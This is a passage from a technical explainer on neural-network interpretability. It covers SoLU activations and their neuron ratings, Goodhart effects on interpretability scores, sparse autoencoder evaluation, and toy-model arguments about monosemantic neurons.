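|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

SoLU makes large values suppress small ones. Inputs of 4 and 1 have a ratio of 4 to 1, but after SoLU the ratio is 80 to 1. SoLU also weakens features that are spread over many neurons. With four neurons and inputs of length 4, an input that activates a single neuron keeps 95% of its length, one split evenly between two neurons keeps 47%, and one split evenly among all four keeps 25%.

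Superposition relies on directions that spread over several neurons, like feature C's in the earlier two-neuron example. If SoLU weakens such features, training can reduce the loss by giving an important feature its own neuron.

### The performance cost

Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a drop.

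They then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation σ:

LN(x) = (x − μ) / σ

(Learned scaling and shifting factors usually follow, but the examples below leave them out.) The researchers expected this to fix problems with the scale of the activations and make training easier, and the loss in performance disappeared. They trained models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and each SoLU model predicted text as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. The largest matched an ordinary model 1.01 times its size. Scores on seven sets of benchmark tasks were also similar overall, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The softmax slowed training by less than 1%. Elhage and colleagues thought the comparison might slightly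 understate SoLU's performance because they hadn't tuned the training settings for it.

The ordinary models therefore served as loss-matched baselines, but two models can predict equally well and still differ in what their layers represent. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used a trained linear map to connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, then measured how well the combination predicted text. Feeding a SoLU model's activations into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse at every layer they tried, in models with three and four layers. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent, in a way that tests of the whole model don't easily reveal. A SoLU model was easier to connect to itself than a GeLU model was, so the result probably doesn't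 come from SoLU activations being harder to connect. However, these models had at most 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues don't know whether the difference persists in much larger ones.

### The rating experiment

For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens that strongly activated the neuron. Darker red highlighting marked stronger activations. The rater spent one to two minutes looking for a pattern, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples of such a rule or category.

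Elhage and colleagues compared models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size they randomly chose 60 neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model, for 600 in total. They shuffled the neurons and didn't tell the raters which model each one came from. This blinding was important because the raters were three of the researchers.

To find out how much of any improvement came from the extra LayerNorm, they also trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU, and rated 60 of its neurons.

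| Model size | Ordinary model | LayerNorm only | SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About halfway between the other two (16 layers only) | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | No model | 42% |

The difference in the smaller models is too large to be due to chance. It was about 25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, based on 240 neurons of each kind across the four sizes.

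The result for the 64-layer model is much less certain. Its percentages correspond to 25 of 60 SoLU neurons and 20 of 60 ordinary ones, and the margin of error is about 17 points. SoLU might have had no benefit at this size, or about as much as in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the decline might occur because neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. They said that the 64-layer model did seem to have such concepts, but they also considered it possible that SoLU works less well in very deep models.

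The LayerNorm-only result differed from those of the other two models by about 12 points each, which is also within the margin of error. It suggests that LayerNorm accounts for some of the improvement, but 60 neurons are too few to show how much. The ratings also didn't include a model with SoLU alone, so they don't show how many neurons pass when SoLU suppresses spread features and no LayerNorm restores them.

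The raters disagreed too. One passed about 20% of ordinary neurons and the other two passed about 40%, while all three passed about 60% of SoLU neurons. After unblinding the data, Elhage and colleagues concluded that the first rater had a higher standard and was less willing to ignore small activations. They suggested that SoLU's advantage might be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability. But SoLU shrinks small activations, so a rater who objects to faint highlighting on unrelated words would prefer SoLU neurons even if SoLU had only made the highlighting fainter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring how consistently different people interpret the same unit, for example with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance.

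The raters also saw few examples where the proposed concept was present but the neuron didn't fire. A neuron that responded to only some phrases about music could therefore pass as a music neuron. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that quick ratings would produce false positives and false negatives. They used these ratings because a rigorous study of even a few neurons takes a lot of work, and they expected the ratings to correlate with what such a study would find.

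### How features can hide in small activations

The raters saw each neuron's activation after SoLU but before LayerNorm. The rest of the model receives the activations after LayerNorm, which can make a big difference.

Consider a spread feature that gives the four neurons inputs of (1, 1, 0, 0), and a concentrated feature that gives them (4, 0, 0, 0):

| Stage | Spread feature | Concentrated feature |
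|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1, 0, 0), length 1.41 | (4, 0, 0, 0), length 4.00 |
| After SoLU | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), length 0.52 | (3.79, 0, 0, 0), length 3.79 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.00, 1.00, −1.00, −1.00), length 2.00 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), length 2.00 |

SoLU makes the spread feature about seven times shorter than the concentrated one, but LayerNorm then gives both the same length. Because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, any vector whose coordinates aren't all equal ends up with a length equal to the square root of the number of neurons, which is 2 here.

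Both features activate the first neuron, so it is polysemantic. A rater would see activations of 3.79 for the concentrated feature and 0.37 for the spread one. If the concentrated feature occurs often enough to fill the top 20 examples, the neuron passes. But the model's next matrix receives 1.73 for the concentrated feature and 1.00 for the spread one, so the spread feature still has a considerable effect.

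LayerNorm also cancels part of SoLU. The softmax divides every coordinate by the same sum, and LayerNorm gives the same output when all the coordinates are multiplied or divided by the same positive number. Elhage and colleagues therefore note that

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

A model that used x * exp(x) in place of SoLU would make the same predictions, apart from rounding errors. The exponential would still favour large inputs. SoLU's division makes features spread across several neurons look small, but it affects only the activations people inspect.

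It can also affect which examples raters read. Suppose the four neurons receive spread inputs of (3, 3, 3, 0) on one text and concentrated inputs of (2, 0, 0, 0) on another. With SoLU, the first neuron's activation is 0.98 on the first text and 1.42 on the second, so the second text ranks higher. With x * exp(x), the activations are 60.3 and 14.8, so the first text ranks higher. Raters could therefore see different top-activating examples, and give different ratings, for two models that make exactly the same predictions.

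When both kinds of feature are present, the concentrated one dominates. Adding (1, 1, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0, 0) gives (5, 1, 0, 0), which becomes (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) after SoLU and LayerNorm, almost the same as the result for the concentrated feature alone. Elhage and colleagues suggested that SoLU models might therefore have two tiers of features, with features that line up with neurons dominating whenever they are present and spread features having a large effect only when no such feature is active. They described this as LayerNorm allowing the model to "smuggle" superposition through SoLU.

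### Evidence for hidden features

One reason to believe this explanation is that SoLU alone made the models perform worse, and they recovered when LayerNorm made spread features usable again. Elhage and colleagues called this circumstantial evidence for superposition. LayerNorm might also have helped by making training easier, which was their original reason for adding it, and they claimed only that hidden features explain at least part of the improvement.

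They also collected examples of what activated a variety of neurons, from across the activation range, before and after LayerNorm. Their strong impression was that neurons that had seemed interpretable had many more unrelated examples after LayerNorm, especially among weak activations.

One of the researchers checked this more carefully for a neuron that appeared to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm. The researchers warned that the check might be biased, because it was informal and he knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm. But they found the effect so striking that they believed it was real.

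This is limited evidence about how common such features are, since it covers one neuron and one person's judgement. But it shows why the rating experiment couldn't settle the question, because the raters looked only at strong activations and the unrelated examples were among the weak ones.

In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden features in a one-layer SoLU model. If features are hidden in small activations, some neurons might activate weakly before LayerNorm but have a large effect on the model's output. The researchers took the weakest 10% of activations, removed the corresponding values after LayerNorm, and measured how much the loss changed. They found no distinct group with a large effect. They also looked for places in the text where the MLP layer mattered a lot but no single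 neuron stood out. LayerNorm did not amplify the activations there any more than elsewhere.

The researchers found no compelling evidence and concluded that the question remained open. The project was a hackathon entry that used a small set of prompts, and they hadn't carefully checked the results. The first test could also miss the features in question, because removing any one neuron may change very little if a feature is spread thinly over hundreds of them. A better test would remove the whole direction that carries the feature, but researchers would first have to find that direction.

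### The verdict in 2022

Elhage and colleagues knew about the problem with LayerNorm when they published, and still considered SoLU a net benefit. It helped them understand many more neurons than before, including some in the first MLP layer of large models, where they had previously made almost no progress. For example, they found three neurons in early layers that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and one in a middle layer that responds to numbers only when they are counts of people.

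Some of their interpretations had support beyond the top-activating examples. One neuron in a one-layer SoLU model appears to fire on base64 text, which encodes data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output weights show fairly directly which tokens it makes more or less likely. This neuron makes fragments of random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely, as a base64 neuron should. However, the researchers chose such examples informally and didn't explore ordinary models in the same way.

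They also called SoLU a "double-edged sword", suspecting that it made the remaining features harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm might miss these features and wrongly believe they had a complete list of the layer's features.

### The later caveat

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the description of their rating method. They wrote that they had hoped neurons that are monosemantic when they fire strongly would tend to be monosemantic in general. Further experiments made them less optimistic, at least when someone tries to make strong activations monosemantic, an instance of the Goodhart effect. They concluded that the measure is "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" if the aim is to create monosemantic models.

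In the original article, a rise from 35% to 60% suggested that SoLU had increased the share of monosemantic neurons, mainly because the researchers expected quick ratings to correlate with the results of more thorough investigation. The note withdraws that expectation. Without it, the rise shows only that more neurons had strong activations that fitted a single concept. Some SoLU neurons may be more monosemantic over their full activation range, but the ratings don't show how many.

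The ratings and performance results still stand. Changing the activation function changed how neurons looked to blinded raters, with almost no loss in predictive performance. According to the note, clean top examples are still worth knowing about, since they may show that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than others. Interpretations supported by other evidence, such as the base64 neuron's output weights, don't depend on the ratings.

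The note also doesn't say that SoLU neurons are more mixed than ordinary ones, or that top examples are equally misleading in models that nobody has optimised for them. It gives no results from the further experiments, so readers can't judge how weak the correlation was. Its criticism applies to a score based on top examples, so a better score might still be able to guide design.

The researchers pointed to *Towards Monosemanticity* as a more principled approach. Bricken and colleagues wrote there that their earlier research had relied too heavily on top examples. They divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum, and a blinded rater scored samples from across that range. This took so much work that the rater scored only 412 intervals, from 162 neurons and SAE latents. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the rater couldn't even suggest what it represented.

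Those neurons came from an ordinary one-layer model, so the result doesn't show how SoLU neurons would have scored. Finding out would require rating both kinds of neuron in the same way over their full range of activations. It would also require examining the activations after LayerNorm, because a feature spread across several neurons can be faint before LayerNorm and strong after it.

Other researchers had meanwhile relied on the original result. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested a method for automatically describing neurons on a six-layer SoLU model. The researchers chose this model because earlier work had found that SoLU models had more neurons representing a single feature, an interpretation the note casts doubt on. SoLU did not become standard. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes SoLU transformers as uncommon and calls it a limitation when an interpretability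 method works only on them.

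## How does optimising the score change what it measures?

Elhage and colleagues came to doubt their ratings because of a Goodhart effect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines this as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Here, the goal is a model whose neurons each track one concept over their full activation range, and the proxy is whichever single-concept score the designer uses.

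### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The regressional kind comes from noise. In the simplest model, the score M is the goal G plus a random error:

M = G + error

A design with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also benefited from a lucky error, so its G will usually be less impressive than its M. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. Suppose 40% of the neurons in each of ten designs are clean, and researchers rate 60 neurons from each, as in the SoLU experiment. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 50% on average, although the winning design is no better than the others. Sampling error causes this gap, so it affects every score estimated from a sample of neurons.

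In an extremal Goodhart effect, selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed accurately only up to the speed it was built for. Researchers learn what clean top examples mean by studying ordinary models, where about a third of neurons pass. In a design where most neurons pass, the same rating could mean something else, because the network still has to represent its other features. Elhage and colleagues' unpublished later experiments are the most direct evidence of a Goodhart effect in neuron scores, but their note doesn't establish whether it was extremal or causal.

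A causal effect occurs when someone's intervention changes the relationship between a score and what it measures. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without improving their learning. Some neuron scores can similarly be raised without changing the model. In Filus and Pokuciński's tests, switching the encoder from DINOv3 to CLIP raised MonoSemanticity Scores. SoLU's division by a common sum may have improved the ratings in a similar way, since LayerNorm cancels that division.

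The adversarial kind requires another agent with different goals. For example, a hypothetical company that wanted to advertise its model as interpretable could try several scores and publish the most flattering one. Training can produce a similar result without such an agent, because it rewards a network for representing more features, including in places the score doesn't measure. This case fits the causal kind better.

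### Selecting designs and training on the score

Manheim and Garrabrant note that regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, while causal effects require an intervention. They add that how much all these effects matter depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. Designers can apply very different amounts of optimisation.

A designer who selects by score trains, say, ten models to predict text, scores their neurons and keeps the best design. The score has no influence on any model's weights. A designer who trains on the score adds it to the training objective, for example by minimising

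prediction loss − λ × (average class selectivity index)

where λ sets how much the index counts. Every training step then adjusts all the weights partly in whichever direction raises the index, and training may take many thousands of steps. If there is an easy way to raise the score without reaching the goal, ten designs might all miss it by chance, but training is much more likely to exploit it. With the selectivity index, for example, a neuron could reach a perfect 1 by firing for only a few images from one class.

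SoLU falls somewhere in between. Elhage and colleagues compared only two or three designs at each size, which is very weak selection. But they had invented one of those designs to weaken features that spread over several neurons. When a designer builds a candidate with the score in mind, the number of candidates understates how much the score has been optimised.

### How well cheap measures track single-concept quality

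To know how much to trust a proxy, a designer needs to compare it with a better measure across many designs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) made such a comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It evaluated more than 600 SAEs from seven architectures and sampled over 28,000 latents. Most of the language models the SAEs were trained on had between 70 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

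Zhang and Wang begin by asking what a set of latents is for. Their answer is that latents should be the basic terms in which people explain a model, which they call an atomic interpretable unit basis. They derive five criteria from this:

| Criterion | Requirement | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two latents represent the same concept | Similarity between the latents' directions |
| Completeness | Every concept has a latent | Reconstruction error |
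| Monosemanticity | Each latent represents one concept | DAME |
| No dead units | Every latent is used | How often each latent fires |
| Per-input sparsity | Few latents fire on any one input | Average number of active latents |

All the criteria except sparsity follow from wanting a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. With too few latents, some concepts are missing or have to share a latent, and with too many, some latents are useless or duplicate others. Sparsity is needed because nobody could follow an explanation with a thousand terms, even if every term were clear. Zhang and Wang describe the criteria as necessary but not sufficient, since a latent that meets them might still have little effect on what the model does.

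Averaging a score over all latents treats them as equally important, but some are much more active than others. Zhang and Wang therefore measure each latent's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

If three latents fire at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance on that input is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is the average over all inputs, including those where it doesn't fire. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation on each input. If all 4,096 latents were used equally, any ten would account for 0.24%. Dominance measures only activation, so a dominant latent doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the model's output.

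### How DAME works

Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) is a form of AutoInterp with these steps:

1. Rank the latents by mean dominance, leaving out any that fire in fewer than 80 of the text sequences. Divide the rest into quarters and sample 20 latents from each.
2. Show a language model the 20 sequences that activate a latent most strongly, without the activation values, and ask for a one-sentence description.
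3. From the latent's other sequences, pick one with high activation, one with medium and one with low.
4. Give a judge the description and the three sequences, and ask it to rank them by activation.
5. Repeat this for 20 questions. The latent's score is the share of questions where the judge gets the whole order right.

Guessing would give about 17%, since three sequences have six possible orders. Dominance determines which latents to sample but isn't used to calculate a latent's own score.

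Suppose the three snippets are about chess, baking and gardening, and the chess neuron from earlier activates at 10, 2 and 0 on them. A judge with the description "chess" can put the chess snippet first but has to guess the order of the other two, so it gets half of these questions right. Ranking therefore lowers the DAME score of a description that ignores weak activations. But a list of concepts can score well on DAME, as on other AutoInterp scores. With the description "mainly chess, sometimes baking or shipping", the judge would get every question right. Zhang and Wang asked for descriptions of at most 15 words to discourage such lists, but the descriptions averaged about 23.

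They also tested DAME on 80 artificial features with known rules. For each feature, they wrote a correct description and one that swapped the high and medium activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts activations on a numerical scale did so for 67, and methods based only on whether a feature fires did so for at most 22.

### Dominant latents are harder to interpret

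The judge ranked the sequences correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. It did worse on the dominant quarter in 65.2% of SAEs. The average difference is small but statistically very clear. It was largest for BatchTopK SAEs (5.9 percentage points), which limit the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, and for TopK SAEs (5.1 points).

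Two architectures, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant difference. Zhang and Wang suspect this is because their Gated and JumpReLU SAEs weren't very sparse. The median Gated SAE had 1,383 active latents per input, more than the number of dimensions in the layer it was meant to simplify.

Dominant latents tend to fire more often, which might itself make their activations harder to rank. But when Zhang and Wang compared dominant latents with others that fired about equally often, a difference of about 2 points remained. Longer descriptions didn't remove it either. They also tested every combination of two language models as describer and judge on six SAEs. The dominant quarter always did worse on average, but the difference ranged from 3 to 19 points, so its size depends heavily on which models describe and judge.

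Experiments on artificial data do not need a judge. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on data generated from 128 known concepts and measured how much better each latent matched its best concept than its second-best. This margin was significantly smaller for dominant latents in 71 of the SAEs. Dominant latents did match their best concept more closely than other latents did, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.27. They matched "A or B" combinations even better (0.62, against 0.36 for other latents), as one would expect of a latent that responds to two concepts.

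The evidence from larger models is weaker. For Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the dominant quarter did worse in 42%, 50% and 42% of SAEs respectively, about what we would expect if there were no effect. For Gemma-2-9B, the figure was 75%.

### Sparsity as a target

People who train SAEs usually reward sparsity, hoping to get cleaner latents. Zhang and Wang found that sparser SAEs often had higher dominance. For SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, this was true in 17 of 18 combinations of architecture and dictionary size, though each combination included only three SAEs. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between sparsity and dominance was 0.84 to 0.99 among standard ReLU SAEs but slightly negative among TopK SAEs. The pattern therefore depends on the architecture and the model.

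A latent's dominance could rise without the latent becoming any cleaner. Suppose a latent fires at 1 on every input, as do 99 others. Its dominance is 1%. If training silences 80 of the others, its dominance rises to 5%. Zhang and Wang leave open whether stronger sparsity constraints break features into finer parts or mostly suppress the less dominant latents. They compared sparsity with DAME scores in 88 groups of SAEs, with the same architecture and dictionary size within each group. The correlation was statistically significant in only 3.4% of the groups, less than the 5% expected by chance.

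SAEs can also meet the usual targets by splitting a feature between two latents that have nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one SAE, one latent fired on "they" and another on "he" or "she", and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76. The SAE stays sparse because only one of the two needs to fire at a time, and neither counts as dead because both get used. A score computed on one latent at a time could rate both as very clean without showing that they add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction. In the median SAE, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many of these near-duplicate directions as average.

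### The training-time composite

DAME takes a lot of computation, so people often judge an SAE during training by a composite of three measures that take less: the share of dead latents, the number of active latents and the reconstruction error. Zhang and Wang compared rankings by this composite with rankings by DAME. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the most dominant quarter of latents but only 0.36 for all latents. These figures compare the most dominant latents with the whole set, and DAME samples high, medium and low activations for both. Zhang and Wang instead describe the difference as a contrast between a feature's strongest activations and its full activation range.

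The rankings agreed even less at the top, where a designer would be choosing. Only one or two of the ten best configurations by the composite were also among the ten best by DAME. Judging by the significance level reported for the weaker correlation, there were roughly 50 configurations, so two unrelated rankings would share about two of their top ten. If the scores were normally distributed, we would expect about four in common at a correlation of 0.36 and about six at 0.71. Ten configurations are too few for a firm conclusion, but the composite may be least informative among the best designs.

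Zhang and Wang did not train or select any SAE by its composite or DAME score. These figures therefore show how imperfect the proxy was before anyone optimised it, although ordinary SAE training already optimises for sparsity and low reconstruction error. They don't show a Goodhart effect. The correlations also can't be applied to neurons in different architectures, because those neurons have no reconstruction error.

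### What selection can gain

The correlations can still show how much selection by an imperfect proxy is worth. Suppose designs vary normally in both the proxy and the goal, with a correlation of r. The highest proxy score among ten random designs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in the goal is r times that:

0.71 × 1.54 = 1.09 standard deviations

0.36 × 1.54 = 0.55 standard deviations

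If the true share of clean neurons had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across designs, optimising a perfect score would raise that share by 7.7 points, compared with 5.5 for the stronger proxy and 2.8 for the weaker one.

This calculation treats rank correlations as linear correlations. If scores are normally distributed, converting rank correlations to linear ones makes little difference, raising the gains to 1.12 and 0.58. The assumptions that scores are normally distributed and that the correlation is as strong among the best designs as elsewhere matter more.

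With more designs to choose from, the expected gains (in standard deviations) are:

| Designs compared | Gain in proxy | Gain in goal, r = 0.71 | Gain in goal, r = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.78 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.30 | 1.17 |

Choosing among about 500 designs with the weaker proxy gains as much as choosing among ten with the stronger one. With ten designs, the winner would be worse than the average design about 28% of the time with the weaker proxy and 9% with the stronger one.

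But the expected gain is always positive and keeps growing with the number of designs. In this model, which includes only the regressional effect, choosing by a weak score gives disappointing results but is still better than choosing at random. The case against using a score to guide design therefore rests on the extremal and causal effects, which can reduce r or make it negative as optimisation proceeds. The table holds r constant, so it cannot rule this out.

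### Checking with a second measure

One reply is that designers can optimise an imperfect score as long as they check the result with a second measure that they haven't optimised. If the second measure rises too, the improvement is probably real. This works well when the two measures have unrelated errors. Suppose each measure is the sum of the goal and an independent error, and the goal and both errors each have a variance of 1. Choosing the best of ten designs by the first measure raises that measure by 2.18 units on average, but raises the goal by only 1.09. The second measure also rises by 1.09 on average, so it correctly estimates the average improvement.

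Checking against a second measure fails when the two measures share an error. Suppose this shared error has a variance of 1. Selection now raises the second measure by 1.78 units but the goal by only 0.89, because half of the apparent improvement comes from the shared error.

Neuron scores often share errors. Precision and Clarity, for example, both use only top-activating examples, so both could rise if a design moved unrelated features into weaker activations. The MonoSemanticity Score would be a better check because it covers the full range of activations. Two AutoInterp scores may also share the limitations of their judge. Zhang and Wang expect changes to the judge or the prompts to shift all such scores, including DAME, in related ways.

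The second measure might also be unable to detect the problem. Zhang and Wang took two SAEs in which dominant latents had done worse on DAME, by 11.8 and 9.5 points, and retested the same latents with a score that only records whether a latent fires. The differences disappeared (0.1 and 0.4 points in the other direction). Part of this may be a regressional effect, because they chose the two SAEs for having a difference on DAME. Small samples, such as the 60 neurons from each model in the SoLU ratings, could also easily hide a moderate loss.

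Even a good check becomes less reliable when designers use it repeatedly. If they reject a design because it fails on the second measure, adjust it and try again, they are optimising both measures, and the second is open to the same Goodhart effects as the first. They can limit this by holding back one measure until they have settled on a design, and then reporting the result whatever it is.

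## Can an architecture make every neuron track one concept?

Even a perfect measure of single-concept neurons would be of limited use if no architecture could produce them. Small networks can come close to having one concept per neuron when they have more neurons than features. Language models may be unable to, because of the loss function they minimise in training.

### Toy models with enough neurons

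In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance. Each of the 512 features had a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in an input, with a random strength between 0 and 1, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the original values. It had one layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024, and training minimised the squared error.

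To score a neuron, they presented each feature alone at full strength and recorded the activations:

r = (largest activation for any feature) / (sum of activations for all features)

They called a neuron monosemantic if r was above 0.999. A neuron that responds equally to two features gets 0.5, and the chess neuron from earlier would get 10/14, or 0.71. Adding features that don't activate the neuron leaves r unchanged, which is an advantage over the class selectivity index. But computing r requires a complete list of features, which nobody has for a real model.

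Networks with the same architecture reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step). At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons fired for most of the features.

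The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out faint interference from other features, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias at about −1. No neuron fires at that level, which prevents learning, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the network's activations, worked about as well.

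Both of these methods change only the training. Adding neurons, which changes the architecture, also helped. The loss fell until there were more neurons than features, and after that, extra neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones. Starting with negative biases slightly raised the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly lowered it in wider ones. Jermyn and colleagues took this as weak evidence that polysemanticity compensates for a shortage of neurons.

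Extra neurons also take more compute. The researchers tried to reduce it by leaving out connections at random, but even modest reductions raised the loss so much that ordinary layers had a lower loss for the same compute.

The results depend on features being rare. When an average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. On a harder task, computing absolute values, negative starting biases weren't enough without a high learning rate or slower decay. The researchers also tried SoLU, but they stopped without clear results because those networks behaved so differently.

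### The neurons that stayed mixed

Even the cleanest networks had a group of 65 neurons that fired for most features. This group grew with the number of input dimensions, from 33 neurons with 32 dimensions to 130 with 128.

The polysemantic neurons correct for weak signals that the monosemantic neurons ignore, which in one network meant anything below about 0.4. A weak signal still makes it slightly more likely that the feature is present, so the best estimate of the feature's strength is a little above zero. The polysemantic neurons account for this by adding roughly a tenth of each feature's apparent strength to the output, for all the features at once. Together they act almost like a linear function of the 64 inputs. Such a function has at most 64 independent directions, so having many more than 64 polysemantic neurons would add nothing. Jermyn and colleagues don't know why there are always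 slightly more than 64.

All 65 neurons fail by a single-concept score, yet the researchers could explain the whole group in a sentence or two. An architecture that prevented such neurons would probably make the estimates worse.

### Why cross-entropy favours shared neurons

Language models minimise a different loss, cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Bricken, Jermyn and colleagues argued in 2023 that, because of this loss, architecture alone cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. They had originally expected that such a model was possible and would perform badly but still be very useful for research.

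Researchers have tried several ways of making activations sparse, including training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. These models can't have superposition, because no feature can spread over several neurons, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each input contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. Suppose the neuron fires only for A. When it fires, the model predicts the right token with certainty and the loss is zero. When it doesn't, the model can only give B, C and D a probability of 1/3 each, for a loss of ln 3. The average is

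(1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × ln 3 = 0.82

Now suppose the neuron fires for both A and B. Whether or not it fires, two possibilities remain, so the loss is always

ln 2 = 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss. With it, the model is never certain of the next token, but it is also never left with three possibilities.

From this reasoning and their experiments, they concluded that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent many features ambiguously rather than a few features cleanly. They claim that architecture can't make *every* neuron in a language model monosemantic. An architecture could still raise the share of neurons that are.

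### Why squared error is different

Bricken and colleagues note that squared error may not create the same pressure, as their example shows. Suppose the model outputs four numbers, and the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If the neuron fires only for A, the error is zero for A. For the other three features, the best output is 1/3 for each of B, C and D, which gives an error of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. The average error across all four features is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model outputs 1/2 for each of two tokens, and the error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5, the same as when the neuron fires only for A.

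The difference lies in the cost of crowding. If g features share the same neuron state, their total cost is proportional to g ln g under cross-entropy and g − 1 under squared error:

| Features sharing a state | Cross-entropy cost | Squared-error cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.30 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.55 | 3 |

Under cross-entropy, each feature added to a state that already represents others raises the loss more than the previous one did, so spreading features evenly across states lowers the loss. Under squared error, each added feature raises the loss by the same amount, so the way the model divides features among states doesn't affect the loss.

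Squared error can even be lower when a neuron tracks only one concept. If errors on A's output count double, the loss stays at 0.5 when the neuron tracks only A but rises to 0.625 when A shares it. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found a similar pattern in another toy model, where many features either had a whole dimension each or were not represented at all, depending on their importance.

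Sparse autoencoders minimise squared error, so Bricken and colleagues could use them without their own objection applying. But squared error doesn't guarantee that each latent represents only one feature. The example assumes that only one feature is present at a time. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that when features often occur together, optimising for both sparsity and accurate reconstruction produces polysemantic latents. If features A and B usually appear together, for instance, one latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct both fairly well.

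### What happens with more neurons

Bricken and colleagues calculated an example with only one neuron. The calculations below extend their example and are not from their article. The features are still equally likely and never occur together, and at most one neuron can fire at a time. A layer with m neurons has m + 1 distinguishable states, including the one in which no neuron fires. If g of the N features share a state, that state adds (g/N) ln g to the loss.

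| Features | Neurons | States | Loss with single-concept neurons | Lowest loss with a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.17 |

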